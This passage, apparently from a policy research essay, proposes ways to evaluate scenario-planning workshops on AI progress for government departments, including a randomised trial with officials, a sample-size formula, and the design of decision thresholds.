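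Any improvement could have other causes. AI changed so much between 2025 and 2026 that most departments would have revised their plans anyway. Comparing departments that used the scenarios with those that did not is little better, because the keenest departments are likely to ask for workshops first. The office could avoid both problems by drawing lots to decide which policy teams get a workshop this spring and which get it in the autumn. In the summer, the teams still waiting would show how plans were changing without a workshop. Even then, the assessors would learn only whether teams had followed the advice, which does not guarantee a good plan.

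An evaluator can get more detail by tracing one decision back to a forecast. This involves reading the drafts, interviewing the people involved and asking what they would have done without the forecast. People remember their earlier views badly, so it helps if officials write down their preferred option and their reasons before they read the scenarios. For instance, the health department's decision to set aside slow AI progress would be easier to assess if its officials had first recorded what they expected and which policies they favoured.

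Evaluators should study failures as well as successes. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises the scenario planning literature for its many success stories, which don't show when the method fails, and examines a failed case. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares that failure with a success and concludes that interviews beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready to use scenarios. Two cases are too few to establish how often scenarios help, but they can suggest what a larger trial should measure.

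### A trial with officials

A government could run a useful trial with about 180 officials, 14 from each of the 13 departments and public bodies that took part in the UK workshops. Researchers would randomly assign each department's officials to three groups. The first would read one central forecast, the second four contrasting accounts without probabilities, and the third the same four accounts with probabilities for ranges of the outcome. Derbyshire and colleagues worry that managers in one organisation will discuss the exercise across groups, so everyone should finish in a single two-hour session.

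Each official would make 12 decisions about invented technologies. The researchers would generate each technology's future from a known distribution, so they could calculate the expected loss from every choice. Officials would then get no credit for a bad decision that happened to turn out well. The third group's probabilities should come from a panel of forecasters who had seen only the technology's past. Probabilities taken straight from the known distribution would be free of forecasters' errors, which would give the group an unrealistic advantage.

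All three groups should have the same amount to read. Otherwise, a benefit from the ensemble might come only from having more information. If each briefing is 600 words long, the second group would get four accounts of 150 words each, and reading all 12 briefings would take about half an hour.

The number of officials depends on how large a difference the government wants to detect. Suppose one group chooses the cheaper option 50% of the time and another 65% of the time. If each official makes *m* decisions, and *r* is the correlation between one official's results, the number needed in each group is roughly

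$$n=\frac{z^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\cdot\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}$$

With *r* = 0.2 and *z* = 3.24, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference after allowing for three comparisons between groups, the formula gives 59 people. Departments could spare that many for two hours. Detecting a difference of only five percentage points would require about nine times as many, which is probably impractical.

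The decisions should include both cheap and expensive precautions, with thresholds of 5%, 20% and 50%. If the cost-loss calculation is a good guide, stated probabilities should help most at 5%, where four accounts alone give the least guidance. At 50%, officials who read a vivid account of disaster may buy protection they don't need. Averaging the results over all the decisions could hide both effects.

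Officials should also make each choice before reading the briefing, which would show whether any of the three formats beats having no forecast. Afterwards, they should state how likely they think the worst outcome is. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025), participants interpreted "plausible" and "probable" similarly, so officials in the second group may well infer probabilities that the editor never intended. Officials should rate the briefings too, so that the researchers can see whether the format they like best also leads to the decisions that cost the least.

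Tests with invented technologies cannot show whether forecasts of AI itself are good enough to be useful. To test that, the groups could keep their formats for a year and make small budget decisions each quarter that depend on real AI measurements. The results would need careful interpretation, because one year of fast progress would make the most cautious group look wise whatever format it had used. A follow-up on the invented cases after three months would cost less and would show how long the effect of scenarios lasts, which Phadnis and colleagues left open. If the effect fades within weeks, officials should read the ensemble shortly before they decide.
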